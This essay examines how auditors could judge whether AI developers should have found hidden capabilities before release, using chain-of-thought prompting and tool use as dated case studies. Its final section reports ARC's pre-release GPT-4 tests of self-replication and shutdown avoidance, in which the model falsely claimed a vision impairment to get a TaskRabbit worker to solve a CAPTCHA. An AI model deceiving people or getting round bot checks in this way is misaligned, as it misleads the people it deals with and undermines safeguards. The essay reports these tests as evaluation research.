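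Other people's failure to find something is good evidence that it was hard to find only if they tried. Calmar had wanted a better sprayer and assigned engineers to develop one. Brown and colleagues were not searching for hidden abilities in GPT-3, so the fact that they didn't report one doesn't count as a failed attempt.

Testers also may not know what problem they are trying to solve. In patent law, the test for obviousness starts from a need, such as stopping a bottle from leaking, and concerns whether the solution was obvious. Testers have a similar starting point when a model scores poorly on arithmetic, but not when nobody has thought to test for a capability. Asking whether they would have found "the solution" in that case assumes they knew there was something to look for.

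The presumption of complete knowledge is harsher in an audit than in patent law. Patent law makes it because a patent on something already public would stop everyone else from using it, however few people had read about it. But when an audit assigns blame, a tester who missed an obscure post in another language has a reasonable excuse. Developers can still easily search papers and popular forums before a release, much as an engineer can search patents. A fair rule would presume that they know what such a search would have turned up, along with anything in their own internal notes.

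The largest difference is that a developer has to ask whether a search is worth its cost, which a patent examiner never does. If a search costs $200,000 and has a 10% chance of preventing $10 million of harm, the capability is not findable under a 50% standard, but the search is worth making because it prevents $1 million of harm on average. A capability may also be easy to find but so harmless that nobody had a duty to look. Deciding whether a capability was findable therefore doesn't settle whether the developer tested enough.

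### Two European standards of care

European law has two models for that further judgment. Neither applied to the release of GPT-3 in 2020, but they show how differently rule-makers can treat an unknown defect.

The first is the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, whose rules for the most advanced models appear in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The Code is not legally binding, but developers can use it to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act, according to the Institute's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*. Those duties apply to new models from August 2, 2025, with enforcement from August 2, 2026, according to its *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

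Developers who sign the Code accept that they will often have to use at least the "state of the art" in assessing and reducing risk, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule the risk out. For elicitation, this most naturally means that testers should use the best techniques available when they test, and are not at fault for lacking one that nobody had. Developers also have to consider the software and computing power that users can foreseeably combine with a model. A test that allowed no tools and only very short answers would be hard to defend if users would obviously have tools and be able to get longer answers.

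The Code accounts for cost indirectly, by making the depth of the assessment proportionate to the risk. Under the Code, signatories carry out a full assessment before putting a model on the market, run lighter tests throughout its life and monitor it after release.

The second model is strict liability, under which a manufacturer can owe compensation even if it was not careless. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) covers software, and DataGuidance's *Product Liability Directive published in EU Official Journal* (2024) notes that the directive treats AI developers as manufacturers. The directive will apply to products that reach the market after December 8, 2026, according to wording the EU corrected in May 2026. A 1985 directive still covers earlier products.

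A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the "objective state of scientific and technical knowledge" at the time. The defense depends on what someone could have discovered, whereas the EPO's patent test asks what someone would have done. It also doesn't take into account the effort or expense of a search. Read literally, the defense might almost never protect a developer whose model causes harm through an unforeseen prompt. Users who find such a prompt a month after release usually needed no new science to do it, so someone could have found it before release. Courts might instead decide that the relevant knowledge must include some reason to try the prompt, which would bring the defense closer to the EPO's test.

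The European Union text also extends the relevant period beyond release for as long as the product stays within the manufacturer's control, which includes being able to supply updates. If a model runs on the developer's own servers, a trick that users publish in May may defeat the defense for harm in June, even if nobody could have found the trick before the model's release in March. An audit of pre-release testing has to separate what could have been found before release from what could have been found only later.

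The defense matters only once a defect has caused a listed kind of damage, such as injury, damage to private property or the loss of personal data files, so an unexpected capability that causes no such damage would not trigger it. Member states may also withdraw the defense by keeping existing national rules or by adopting new ones for specific kinds of product where the public interest justifies them. A developer might therefore follow the Code carefully and still owe compensation.

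### A working scale

Neither patent law nor the two European standards provides a way to compare one AI discovery with another, so the scale below is a working proposal for doing that. It grades the strongest precursor that existed on the release date. The example is a hypothetical trick in which a model translates a rare language much better after the user gives it a list of useful words.

| Grade | What the record contains | Invented example |
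|---|---|---|
| 1 | Someone had shown the capability or technique on this model or a close predecessor | A user had posted the trick for the developer's previous, smaller model |
| 2 | Someone had published the method, but only for other models or training methods | Researchers had trained a different kind of translation system on word lists |
| 3 | Only a general idea existed, in another field or in human practice | Language teachers gave students word lists before a difficult text |
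| 4 | A search finds no trace | Nothing similar turns up |

"Close predecessor" needs a definition before the search begins, such as a model from the same developer that differs mainly in size. Private demonstrations count toward grade 1 if the developer's staff knew of them, because the scale measures what the testers had available, not who deserves credit for the idea.

A lower number generally makes a stronger case against the testers, but the grade alone doesn't settle whether they were at fault. Under grade 2, the auditor still has to ask whether a competent team would have expected the method to work on the new model. Grade 3 is easy to assign too generously, because almost any successful prompt resembles some human habit. The testers may be at fault even under grade 4, since a routine step may have been too ordinary for anyone to write down.

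Two more things should be recorded with the grade. The first is the time needed to try the technique once someone has thought of it, which may be a minute for a new prompt or several weeks for a new tool. The second is the time needed to find the idea among the other candidates, which depends on how many there are. At ten minutes each, ten candidate prompts take less than two hours to try, while ten thousand take one person about ten months of full-time work.

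The other entry is whether the tests then in use would have shown the effect. A test that only compares the probabilities a model gives to four printed answers doesn't let the model write out its working. Averages can also hide an effect. If a technique raises the score on one of 50 tasks from 5% to 60%, the overall average rises by only 1.1 points, and a tester who looks only at the average may take that for noise.

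## Checking the record: step-by-step prompting

Users had GPT-3 working through sums one step at a time by July 17, 2020, about five weeks after OpenAI opened its test program on June 11. That gap is much shorter than the 19 months Matuschak counts, which end with the paper that made the technique famous. But these successes still came after the first release, so OpenAI's testers could not have read about them while testing. Any argument that the testers should have found the technique has to rest on what was public before June 2020 and how hard it was to get from there to a working prompt.

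### Before GPT-3

The closest precursor from that period is *Program Induction by Rationale Generation* (2017). Ling and colleagues collected about 100,000 multiple-choice algebra problems with written explanations, and trained a neural network to write an explanation before it chose an answer. They reasoned that going straight from the question to the answer is very hard to learn, and that small steps make it easier.

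Ling's 2017 work contained most of the idea behind step-by-step prompting, but it didn't use a prompt. The network learned to write explanations from a huge collection of them, and nobody at the time had a model that could learn to do so from a handful. In May 2020, Brown and colleagues showed that GPT-3 could do many tasks after seeing a few examples. An engineer who had read both papers could have combined them by adding the worked steps to each solved example in the prompt.

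The GPT-3 paper also gave readers a reason to try step-by-step prompting. The prompts for its arithmetic tests asked for only the answer, and GPT-3 got essentially every two-digit addition right, but only 29.2% of two-digit multiplications and 21.3% of short calculations with several operations, such as 9 × (7 + 5). Brown and colleagues reported these scores without trying to raise them by having the model show its working. A teacher who saw the same marks might well ask to see the pupil's working, but that comparison is easier to think of once you know that step-by-step prompting works.

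### The summer of 2020

The first known successes came from AI Dungeon, a game in which players type whatever they like and a language model continues the story. Its paid "Dragon" setting ran on GPT-3. According to Gwern's *NN Inner Monologue* (2021), players noticed in July 2020 that Dragon failed most simple multiplication problems but could solve them if the player set up a conversation with a fictional character who worked through the problem step by step.

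Gwern's *‘inner monologue (AI)’ directory* lists several of the original posts. The earliest seem to be from 4chan, an anonymous message board, where players gave arithmetic problems to characters such as Holo the Wise Wolf. A user called kleptid posted about the technique on Twitter on July 17. Later that year another user, blixt, reported that having GPT-3 add its own "internal monologue" in parentheses helped.

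The game may explain why players found step-by-step prompting so quickly. They already had a character to talk to, and asking a character to explain something is ordinary in a story. Someone running GPT-3 on a fixed set of questions, with a program checking each answer against a key, has no character and no obvious reason to invent one. So the players' speed is weaker evidence about professional testers than it first appears.

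The fullest account from that summer is Robertson (2020), *You Can Probably Amplify GPT3 Directly*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong. Robertson used AI Dungeon to add up a list of numbers. He first questioned the model until it described a usable method. Then he ran two copies of the game. One copy took the first number off the list, the other added that number to a running total, and Robertson carried the results between them. For the list 9, 3, 4, 5, they reached the correct total of 21. Twice along the way, he asked for a new response because the first was not an answer.

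Robertson's method only partly overlaps with step-by-step prompting, in which the model writes all the steps in one continuous text and so has to work out for itself what comes next. Robertson made those decisions and moved the numbers, so the sum of 21 shows mainly that GPT-3 could do each small step. One reader of the post warned that the most impressive demonstrations would tend to be those that best hid how much work the human was doing, but thought this one did so only a little.

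Still, parts of the post resemble step-by-step prompting. Robertson taught the adding copy to restate each sum before giving its total. He also tried to teach it to carry digits, with mixed results. It got 278 + 56 and 245 + 76 right, but then answered 1,241 for 115 + 23. The post therefore counts as a precursor for any model released later. Robertson's slides, *GPT3*, list "chaining" as a prompting method and describe it as breaking questions up. An auditor who defines the capability as solving multi-step problems does not have to decide whether chaining and step-by-step prompting are the same thing, since either would count if it raised the score enough.

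### From forum posts to famous papers

The next clear step came in February 2021, when Reynolds and McDonell's *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* advised users to have GPT-3 reason before it answers, and suggested the line "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps." This was eight months after the first outsiders got access to GPT-3, and 15 months before another paper made a very similar line famous.

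OpenAI's researchers were training models on written solution steps by October 2021. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe and colleagues collected about 8,500 grade-school math problems with worked solutions, now known as GSM8K, and fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 on them. A mid-sized version scored 20.6% when trained to write out the steps and 5.2% when trained to give only the final answer. Their best system wrote many solutions and used a second model to pick one. According to OpenAI's announcement, it scored 55%, and a small sample of children aged 9 to 12 scored 60% on the same problems.

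A month later Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021), in *Show Your Work*, described a "scratchpad", a space in which a model writes intermediate results before its answer. Most of them worked at Google. So did Wei and colleagues, who gave the technique its usual name in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (January 2022). They wrote prompts with eight worked examples and compared them with prompts that had the same examples without the working. On GSM8K the benefit depended heavily on the model:

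| Model | Parameters | Answer only | With worked steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| UL2 | 20 billion | 4.1% | 4.4% |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 6.5% | 14.3% |
| GPT-3 (a later version) | 175 billion | 15.6% | 46.9% |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9% | 56.9% |

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in the network, and larger models have more of them. These four models differed in training as well as size, but Wei and colleagues found the same pattern within single families of models. Small models wrote fluent but wrong steps.

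Finally, Kojima and colleagues showed in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (May 2022) that the worked examples were unnecessary. Adding "Let's think step by step" after the question raised the score from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K. Several other phrases did nearly as well. "Let's think about this logically" reached 74.5% on MultiArith. A tester in 2020 therefore did not need to find one exact phrase, which makes the search look easier than it would if only the famous phrase had worked.

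These large gains don't show what the testers of 2020 would have seen. The GPT-3 in both papers was a later version that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, which makes a model more likely to do something useful when told to think step by step. The players' posts are about the model those testers had, but they show successes that people chose to share and give no score on a fixed set of problems. The best evidence probably comes from a model of similar size without the extra training. Nye and colleagues tested one with 137 billion parameters, and writing out the steps roughly doubled its low scores.

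### Why writing out the steps helps

A model like GPT-3 produces each word by passing the text so far through a fixed number of layers of calculation. It does about the same amount of calculation for the next word whether the question is 2 + 2 or a problem with five stages. If the model has to answer immediately, all five stages must fit into one pass through the layers.

When the model writes the result of the first stage, that result becomes part of the text it reads before writing the second. The model gets a new pass through the network for every word, and it can look back at earlier results instead of holding them all internally. Nye and colleagues suggest that writing also helps because a written number is exact. A value that exists only inside the network may be slightly off, and the error can grow at each stage.

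Nye and colleagues also tested whether the benefit came from the extra information in worked solutions, from which a model might learn more about arithmetic than from bare answers. They trained a model to do long addition with the steps written out, then trained it to answer directly. It did not do significantly better than a model trained only to answer directly. For addition, at least, the benefit seems to come from writing the steps at the time of answering.

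Gwern offers a simple model of the gain. If a problem has n steps, the model gets each one right with probability P, and any mistake ruins the answer, then:

Chance of a correct answer = Pⁿ

With five steps and P = 90%, the chance of getting every step right is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. With P = 99%, it is about 95%. Writing the steps out turns one hard task into several easy ones, so a modest improvement on each step greatly improves the final answer. Gwern estimates that getting the same gain without changing the prompt might take a model more than ten times the size.

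The formula may also explain why small models gain so little. If a small model gets each step right only 60% of the time, it will finish a five-step problem correctly about 8% of the time. The formula is only approximate, since it assumes that mistakes are independent and that the model never corrects one.

The models of 2020 did not usually write out their steps unprompted. Gwern tentatively suggests that this was because they imitated ordinary writing, in which people seldom show all their working. A tester who asked GPT-3 many questions would mostly have seen immediate answers, and so would have been unlikely to discover the technique by accident.

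Gwern puts the threshold for the effect with prompting at more than 80 billion parameters. With fine-tuning, much smaller models can benefit. Nye and colleagues trained models of between 2 million and 1 billion parameters on additions of up to eight digits. Above a certain size, the models that wrote out the steps learned the task, while those that answered directly failed even at 1 billion parameters. On additions of nine or ten digits, longer than any in training, the models that answered directly failed completely, while the others kept improving with size.

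GPT-2, which OpenAI finished in 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters. If engineers had fine-tuned it on written steps, they could probably have learned that such steps help with arithmetic. With prompts alone, they would probably have concluded the opposite.

### How a tester could have tried it and missed it

Nye and colleagues had the idea, but some of their results would still have looked like failures to a hurried reader, so the idea alone would not have been enough.

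| Task | How the model learned it | Answer only | With steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluating polynomials | Four examples in the prompt | 8.8% | 20.1% |
| Evaluating polynomials | Fine-tuning (a smaller model, 8 billion parameters) | 31.8% | 50.7% |
| Running short artificial programs | Three examples in the prompt | 11% | 26.5% |
| Running short artificial programs | Fine-tuning | 20% | 41.5% |
| Running programs written by people | Fine-tuning on 374 tasks | 10.3% | 5.1% |
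| Running programs written by people | The same, plus 17,000 programs the model had written | 5.1% | 17.3% |

In the program tasks, the model read a Python program and had to predict its output. When it worked in steps, it wrote down each line in the order the program would run it, along with the current value of every variable, before answering.

The 26.5% result for artificial programs almost went unnoticed. The last line of each example in the prompt stored the final value under the name "output". The model often reached the right value but kept the name the program had used for it, "v0". The scoring program looked for "output" and marked nearly everything wrong, so the score was about zero. Nye and colleagues noticed the mismatch and changed the scoring rule to accept "v0". A tester who looked only at the scores would have concluded that writing out the steps destroyed the model's ability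 to do the task, which it did correctly 11% of the time without them.

The first result on human-written programs could have misled even a careful tester. After fine-tuning on 374 tasks, the model that wrote out its steps solved half as many tasks as the one that answered directly. A task counted as solved only if the model got all three test cases right. When the test cases are counted separately, the model that wrote out its steps did better, with 24.6% correct compared with 22.0%. Writing out the steps was clearly better only after the researchers enlarged the training set with programs that the model itself had written. The best version, trained on still more data, solved 26.6% of the tasks.

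Length was another obstacle, because the model could write at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) and a complete record of a running program is long. Only 212 of the 500 human-written test tasks had records short enough to fit, and Nye and colleagues reported results for those alone. A test that cuts the model off after a few words, as many short-answer tests do, would miss the technique entirely.

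Finding out whether worked examples help may therefore take a few days, because someone has to read the outputs, fix the scoring and try more than one format. An auditor should be careful with the argument that trying them takes ten minutes, since that covers only typing them in. Five engineers could still finish the test well within a month, provided they don't give up after the first bad score.

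### Was it obvious?

Robertson's post contains evidence for both sides. He called the idea "un-original" and thought any patient person with a spare hour could reproduce his results. But readers who tried had trouble. One pasted in Robertson's first question and got back a suggestion to use a function called recursive_sum(). Others suspected that AI Dungeon ran a weaker GPT-3 than OpenAI's own service. Someone, apparently Robertson, admitted in the thread that finding the right prompts "was not trivial" and that he "almost quit several times".

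These remarks are consistent if the first is about the idea and the second is about making it work. Breaking a hard problem into easy parts is very old advice. Getting GPT-3 to do it took persistence, and using a fictional character did not guarantee success. Another player, who wanted AI Dungeon's characters to balance parentheses, looked for one who was good at math and offered $1,000 for cooperation. The game often generated text in which the character wrote the correct answer on the blackboard, but the text didn't include the answer.

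But the difficulty matters less for a professional team than for a hobbyist. Robertson was working through a game that put his questions inside a story. OpenAI's engineers had direct access to the model, control over its settings and as many attempts as they wanted. If one person could get a partial version working through the game, five engineers with the same idea would probably have managed it in a month, though it is less certain that they would have had the idea.

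In November 2021, nearly a year and a half after the first posts, Nye and colleagues wrote that large models could "surprisingly" do complex calculations when asked to go step by step. Researchers have an incentive to describe their results as surprising, so the word is weak evidence by itself. But Nye and colleagues cited none of the earlier work on written steps, including Ling's paper and the 2020 posts. They may not have known of it, or may have considered running programs a different problem. Either way, the connection was not obvious enough for every specialist to make it.

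Two commenters on LessWrong took up the question again after ChatGPT came out in late 2022. One argued that chain-of-thought prompting had stayed within a small circle around AI Dungeon for a few years, and that this had slowed progress considerably. The other doubted that the technique came from AI Dungeon and called it "just the thing you try" to get a model to do math. This second commenter believed that people at the AI labs had discussed it many times, and that it became popular when models became good enough to use it.

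They were arguing mainly about influence, which matters little to an auditor. Even if Google's researchers had never heard of AI Dungeon, the players' posts would still show that outsiders could find the technique in July 2020. The "few years" is also too long. Reynolds and McDonell published their advice seven months after the first posts, and Wei's paper came out a year and a half after them.

The claim about discussions inside the laboratories matters much more. If engineers at OpenAI were talking about worked steps before June 2020, the testers had access to the idea and the case against them is strong. But the comment was written at least two years later and could be describing discussions from 2021 rather than the spring of 2020. A dated message or meeting note from before the release would settle whether the discussions happened in time, and OpenAI is best placed to produce one.

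### Dating the evidence

This case depends largely on the difference between July 2020 and January 2022, and secondary accounts often get such dates wrong. Reisner's *How 4chan Gamers Accidentally Invented AI Reasoning*, published in The Atlantic in April 2026, brought the AI Dungeon story to a wide audience, and other sites soon retold it. Nolan's *4chan Users Discovered Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Before Google Did* puts the players in 2022 and Google's paper in January 2024. AI Prompt Packs' *How 4chan Gamers Discovered AI Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Before Google* puts them in 2022 and 2023. Virtual Uncle's *4chan Figured Out AI Reasoning Two Years Before Google’s Research Team Did* dates the players correctly but misdates Robertson's post to mid-2021.

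All of these mistakes date events too late. An auditor who relied on Nolan would believe that GPT-3 had been in use for about two years before anyone found the technique, and would probably excuse the testers on that basis. The errors therefore help the testers, even though the article is meant to give the players credit.

Original pages can also be hard to date, because people edit them. Gwern's long page on GPT-3 describes experiments from June 2020, but the live version cites papers from 2021. It also includes advice to break a problem into a series of reasoning steps, for instance through a dialogue, since GPT-3 may be unable to solve the whole problem in one pass. If Gwern wrote that in the summer of 2020, both the technique and its explanation were public within weeks of the release, but a 2021 addition would be much weaker evidence. *NN Inner Monologue* has the same problem, since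 it dates from 2021 but describes practices "as of 2023".

An auditor can settle this by finding a copy of the page saved at the time. The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine stores dated copies of web pages, so the auditor can compare the last copy from before the cutoff with the live page. Any text in the saved copy existed by that date and may be older. Quotations elsewhere can also help. *Misc. GPT-3 Information*, a set of notes on the code-sharing site GitHub, repeats Gwern's advice about dialogues. GitHub keeps a dated history of changes to such files, which could show when the advice was added to the notes, and Gwern must have written it by then.

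Each kind of source needs a slightly different check:

- **Forum posts.** The date at the top is the date of the first version. After a reader complained that he could not tell Robertson's words from GPT-3's, Robertson went back and added formatting, so at least part of his post is newer than its date.
- **Message boards.** 4chan deletes old threads, and some of the evidence in Gwern's directory consists of screenshots, which are easy to alter. Independent archives of the board, which record the number and time of each post, are better.
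- **Tweets.** The long number in a tweet's address encodes the time of posting, so an auditor can check the date even from a copied link.
- **Slides.** Robertson's have no date on them. Lara Translate's *The Strange Origin of AI's 'Reasoning' Abilities*, a summary of the Atlantic article, places his talk in September 2020, and a program or invitation from the event would be firmer evidence.
- **Papers.** Authors post revised versions under the original date. The current text of Wei's paper includes results for PaLM, which Google announced only in April 2022, so readers in January saw a different set of figures.

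Readers can also test accusations by comparing versions of a paper. Virtual Uncle claims that Google quietly softened a statement in Wei's paper about being first, but does not identify the versions involved. Anyone can check the claim, because the site that hosts the paper keeps every version.

Asking the people involved is a poor substitute for checking the record. According to Lara Translate, Robertson, now a doctoral student at Stanford, seems to remember little about his discovery.

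### One technique, two verdicts

For GPT-3's first release in June 2020, the strongest known precursor is Ling's paper, which described the method for a different kind of model that learned it through training. This rates grade 2 on the working scale. A dated demonstration on GPT-2 or an internal note about GPT-3 would raise the rating to grade 1. Neither is known to exist, and Gwern says GPT-2 did not have the ability.

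Whether a competent team would have expected the method to work on GPT-3 depends on the team's assignment. Five engineers with a month to raise its scores on multi-step arithmetic would probably have tried adding the intermediate steps to their examples. Their prompts already contained solved problems, the weakness was visible in the scores, and there are a limited number of ways to add detail to a solved problem. A team that had to cover two dozen datasets, as Brown's did, could easily have recorded the weak scores and gone on to the next task. Even the first team's chance of success also depends on how many other ideas it would have wanted to try that month, which we can't tell from the dated record.

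The verdict is more certain if the imagined searcher is the public, as it should be for an inability argument. We don't need to estimate whether the public could have found the technique, because it did, in about five weeks and without any new science. If OpenAI had argued in June 2020 that GPT-3 was safe because it could not do multi-step arithmetic, the argument would have failed by mid-July.

OpenAI made a second release decision in November 2021, when it dropped the waiting list for GPT-3. By then users had demonstrated the technique on the same model, Reynolds and McDonell had published a version of the prompt, and OpenAI's own researchers had measured how much written steps helped. That is grade 1. Bowman dates the discovery to several months after GPT-3's broad public deployment, but if that means this second release, the discovery came more than a year before it.

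ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, is also a grade 1 case. Kojima and colleagues had published their instruction six months earlier and tested it on a model from the same series. Google had used worked steps to evaluate PaLM in April. A tester who left them out by late 2022 would have skipped a routine step that took minutes to look up, and could not have excused this by saying the idea was hard to think of. The omission would matter less for a small model, since Wei's results suggest the prompt would have changed little.

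A step-by-step prompt was as quick to type in 2020 as in 2022, but by 2022 a tester could consult published figures showing that it worked. In June 2020, a tester had a paper about algebra and a table of weak arithmetic scores, but no example of anyone combining the two.

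## Checking the record: tool use

Many people first saw language models operate other software in the spring of 2023, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT plugins and the developer Toran Bruce Richards released Auto-GPT, a program that had GPT-4 work on long tasks by itself. By then, researchers had been publishing tool-use methods for about three years, and outside testers had given GPT-4 tools before its release. A critic therefore can't say that nobody had thought of tool use, but can still ask whether the testers tried hard enough.

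### How a tool call works

A language model only produces text, so it needs a second program to operate a tool for it. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, the 2021 paper by Cobbe and colleagues that introduced GSM8K, used a calculator this way. In one of its problems, Natalia sells 48 clips in April and half as many in May, and the model has to find the total. *Calc-X and Calcformers* (2023) reproduces the solution, which marks each calculation with a pair of brackets. The model and the second program take turns:

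1. The model starts a sentence about May, opens the brackets and writes "48/2=".
2. The program sees the equals sign inside the brackets and pauses the model. It passes 48/2 to a calculator, which returns 24.
3. The program puts 24 into the text, where the model's next word would have gone.
4. The model carries on as if it had written the 24 itself. It finishes the sentence, opens new brackets and writes "48+24=".
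5. The program supplies 72, and the model gives 72 as its answer.

The calculator doesn't check whether the model has entered the right calculation. If the model had written 48 × 2, the calculator would have correctly returned 96, and the model's total would have been wrong.

The same steps work with a search engine or a code interpreter in place of the calculator. If the model can keep making calls until it marks the task as finished, people usually call the model and its tools an agent.

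### The dated record

The earliest relevant precursors are retrieval-augmented models, which search a collection of documents and read the results before answering. Google published one, REALM, in February 2020, and Facebook published another, RAG, in May. The search runs automatically for every question, so the model never writes a tool call. Still, both papers were public before outsiders could use GPT-3. Brown and colleagues compared GPT-3 with RAG in the GPT-3 paper. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, RAG scored 44.5% and GPT-3 scored 29.9%.

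The calculator followed in October 2021. Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned their models on solutions that already contained the brackets, so the models learned to write them as ordinary text. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* reports that the first version of the calculator had bugs, and that fixing them raised the best system's score by about one percentage point.

In December 2021 OpenAI presented WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned to search the web and follow links. Google's LaMDA, a chat model described in January 2022, could use a calculator, a translator and a search system. In May 2022 the company AI21 Labs presented MRKL, which sent each question to a suitable tool, and Google presented TALM, which learned from examples of tool calls.

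ReAct, from researchers at Princeton and Google, showed in October 2022 that a few-shot prompt could be enough to get a language model to use tools. The examples in the prompt alternate between reasoning, an action and its result. PAL followed in November 2022 and Toolformer in February 2023.

OpenAI released GPT-4 on March 14, 2023, plugins followed on March 23, and Auto-GPT appeared on March 30. OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* (2023) credits WebGPT, LaMDA and other earlier systems, and says that many developers were already experimenting with similar ideas.

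Reference lists are an easy place to look up such dates, but they often give late ones. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) dates the GPT-3 paper to July 2020, two months after it came out, and a 2017 paper on learning from human preferences to February 2023, apparently because it uses the date of the latest revision. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) dates ReAct to 2023, the year of the conference that accepted it. An auditor who copied that date would wrongly conclude that ReAct came out after ChatGPT.

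### Adding tools with a prompt

In *PAL*, Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022) changed only the prompt. They used Codex, an OpenAI model trained on computer code as well as ordinary text, and showed it a few word problems solved as short Python programs. In one example, Olivia has $23 and buys five bagels at $3 each. The program stores those three numbers, multiplies to find what she spent and subtracts to find what she has left. The prompt leaves out the answer, $8, because a Python interpreter runs each finished program and calculates the answer.

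The table gives the percentage of problems that Codex solved with three kinds of prompt.

| Test | Answer only | Written steps | Program run by Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems with a single operation | 93.1% | 91.9% | 94.6% |
| GSM8K | 19.7% | 65.6% | 72.0% |
| GSM-Hard | 5.0% | 23.1% | 61.2% |
| Counting objects in a list | 37.6% | 73.0% | 96.7% |

GSM-Hard is GSM8K with one number in each problem replaced by a random whole number of up to seven digits. With the same model and method, the interpreter added 6.4 points over written steps on GSM8K and 38.1 on GSM-Hard. (The paper's text gives slightly different figures for GSM-Hard, which would make the gain about 41 points.) About half the numbers in GSM8K are between 0 and 8, so a calculator helps little there.

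Gao and colleagues also compared the model's written steps for both versions of 25 problems. In 16 cases the steps were nearly identical, which suggests that the model usually set up the right calculation but got the arithmetic wrong.

The gain also depends on the method the interpreter is compared with. When the researchers had the model solve each GSM8K problem 40 times and took its most common answer, it scored 78.0% with written steps and 80.4% with programs. A tester who already used that voting method would have seen a gain of only 2.4 points from the interpreter.

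### Adding tools with training

Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, trained a model to decide for itself when to use a tool. They started with GPT-J, an openly available model with 6.7 billion parameters, and five tools, among them a calculator, a calendar and a search engine for Wikipedia. After seeing a handful of examples for each tool, the model inserted possible calls into a large collection of web text. The researchers ran the calls and kept only the useful ones:

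Usefulness of a call = error without the result − error with the call and its result

The "error" measures how badly the model predicts the words that come next. The researchers measured the error without the result in two ways, with no call at all and with the call but no result, and used the lower value. In one of their examples, 400 out of 1,400 participants, or 29%, passed a test. A calculator result of 0.29 just before "29%" makes that figure easier to predict, so they would probably keep such a call. Finally, they fine-tuned GPT-J on the text with the calls they had kept.

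The researchers then asked the model to complete short factual statements from three collections. It beat the best version without tools by 11.7, 5.2 and 18.6 percentage points, and clearly beat GPT-3, which is about 25 times larger.

In 98.1% of cases, the model called a question-answering tool that was itself a language model with a search system, while GPT-3 had no such help. The comparison shows that a tool can make up for a large difference in model size, but not how well GPT-3 would have done with the same tool.

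### Idea, method and size of gain

People who look back on this history tend to merge three things: the idea that a language model could use an outside program, a working method that others can copy and that has succeeded on at least one model, and the amount that method improves a particular model at a particular task. Someone may publish the idea years before the method, and a method that works on one model may do little for another.

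The table shows what was public before each release, with the grade of the strongest precursor on the working scale.

| Release | Idea | Working method | Size of gain | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, June 2020 | Public | Public for search, with special training | Unknown for GPT-3 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5, as ChatGPT, November 2022 | Public | Public, with training or a prompt | Published for related models | 1 |
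| GPT-4, March 2023 | Public | Public, with training or a prompt | Published for earlier models only | 1 |

A competent team had good reason to try GPT-3 with search. The GPT-3 paper showed a model with search doing better on factual questions, and pasting a few search results into a prompt takes minutes. The team had less reason to try tools in general, because this record has no example from before June 2020 of a model choosing a tool and writing the call.

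The evidence is stronger for GPT-3.5. OpenAI had built WebGPT from GPT-3, a close predecessor, and the Codex model used for PAL belongs to the GPT-3.5 series. WebGPT was nearly a year old when ChatGPT came out, and OpenAI could hardly have missed its own work. A tester could fairly claim to have missed PAL, which appeared less than two weeks before ChatGPT. OpenAI had offered earlier models in the GPT-3.5 series to developers from March 2022, so that could also count as the release date. ReAct and PAL appeared too late to count under that earlier date, but the grade stays the same because of WebGPT.

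Nobody outside OpenAI could have published the size of GPT-4's gain from tool use before its release, because nobody outside had free use of the model. The same will be true of almost any new model. Testers can read about methods before a release, but they have to measure the gain themselves. Published averages, such as those collected in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023), are only a rough guide. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three scaffolds on five recent models and found that the choice of scaffold alone changed a single model's accuracy by as much as 28 points.

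### The tests of GPT-4 before its release

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit whose evaluation team later became METR, tested GPT-4 for OpenAI before its release. ARC checked whether the model could, without human help, copy itself to new computers, earn money and avoid being shut down.

According to OpenAI, ARC connected GPT-4 to a simple loop that let it run code, write out its reasoning and delegate work to copies of itself. ARC's test tasks included setting up a language model on a new server and conducting a phishing attack. ARC found the model "ineffective" at replicating itself.

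The best-known episode involves TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do small jobs. GPT-4 messaged a worker there for help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out automated programs. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have a vision impairment. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) points out that ARC's full account describes heavy human involvement, although the story suggests a very independent agent.

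Some of that involvement was deliberate. Beth Barnes, who led the team, explained in *Crash Testing GPT-4*, an interview from June 2023, that ARC had no good way to connect the model to the internet, so a person acted as the browser, clicking where the model told them to and describing what appeared. ARC accepted this because it was fairly confident that a real browsing tool was "around the corner", and OpenAI did launch one within days of GPT-4. The testers also sometimes picked the best of several suggested actions, or corrected a made-up fact to see whether the model would then succeed.

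These choices made the test a more thorough search for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails even when a human browses for it and its mistakes are corrected, it is likely to fail with the clumsier tools available at the time. Barnes said the team had not found ways to improve the models much on the tasks it cared about.

Besides ARC's tests with tools, OpenAI describes a red teamer who gave GPT-4 a literature search, a tool for looking up molecules and a way to check whether a chemical was for sale. Starting from a harmless leukemia drug, the model found alternatives that could be bought. When it entered a chemical's name where the tool needed a structural code, it got an error and looked up the code. A tester using an ordinary prompt without tools would have missed that ability to recover.

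### What later work on GPT-4 showed

OpenAI's report lists two important gaps in ARC's tests. ARC could not fine-tune the model, and it did not have the final version, which had a longer context window and solved some problems better. The report says no one could reliably judge the released model until both gaps were closed.

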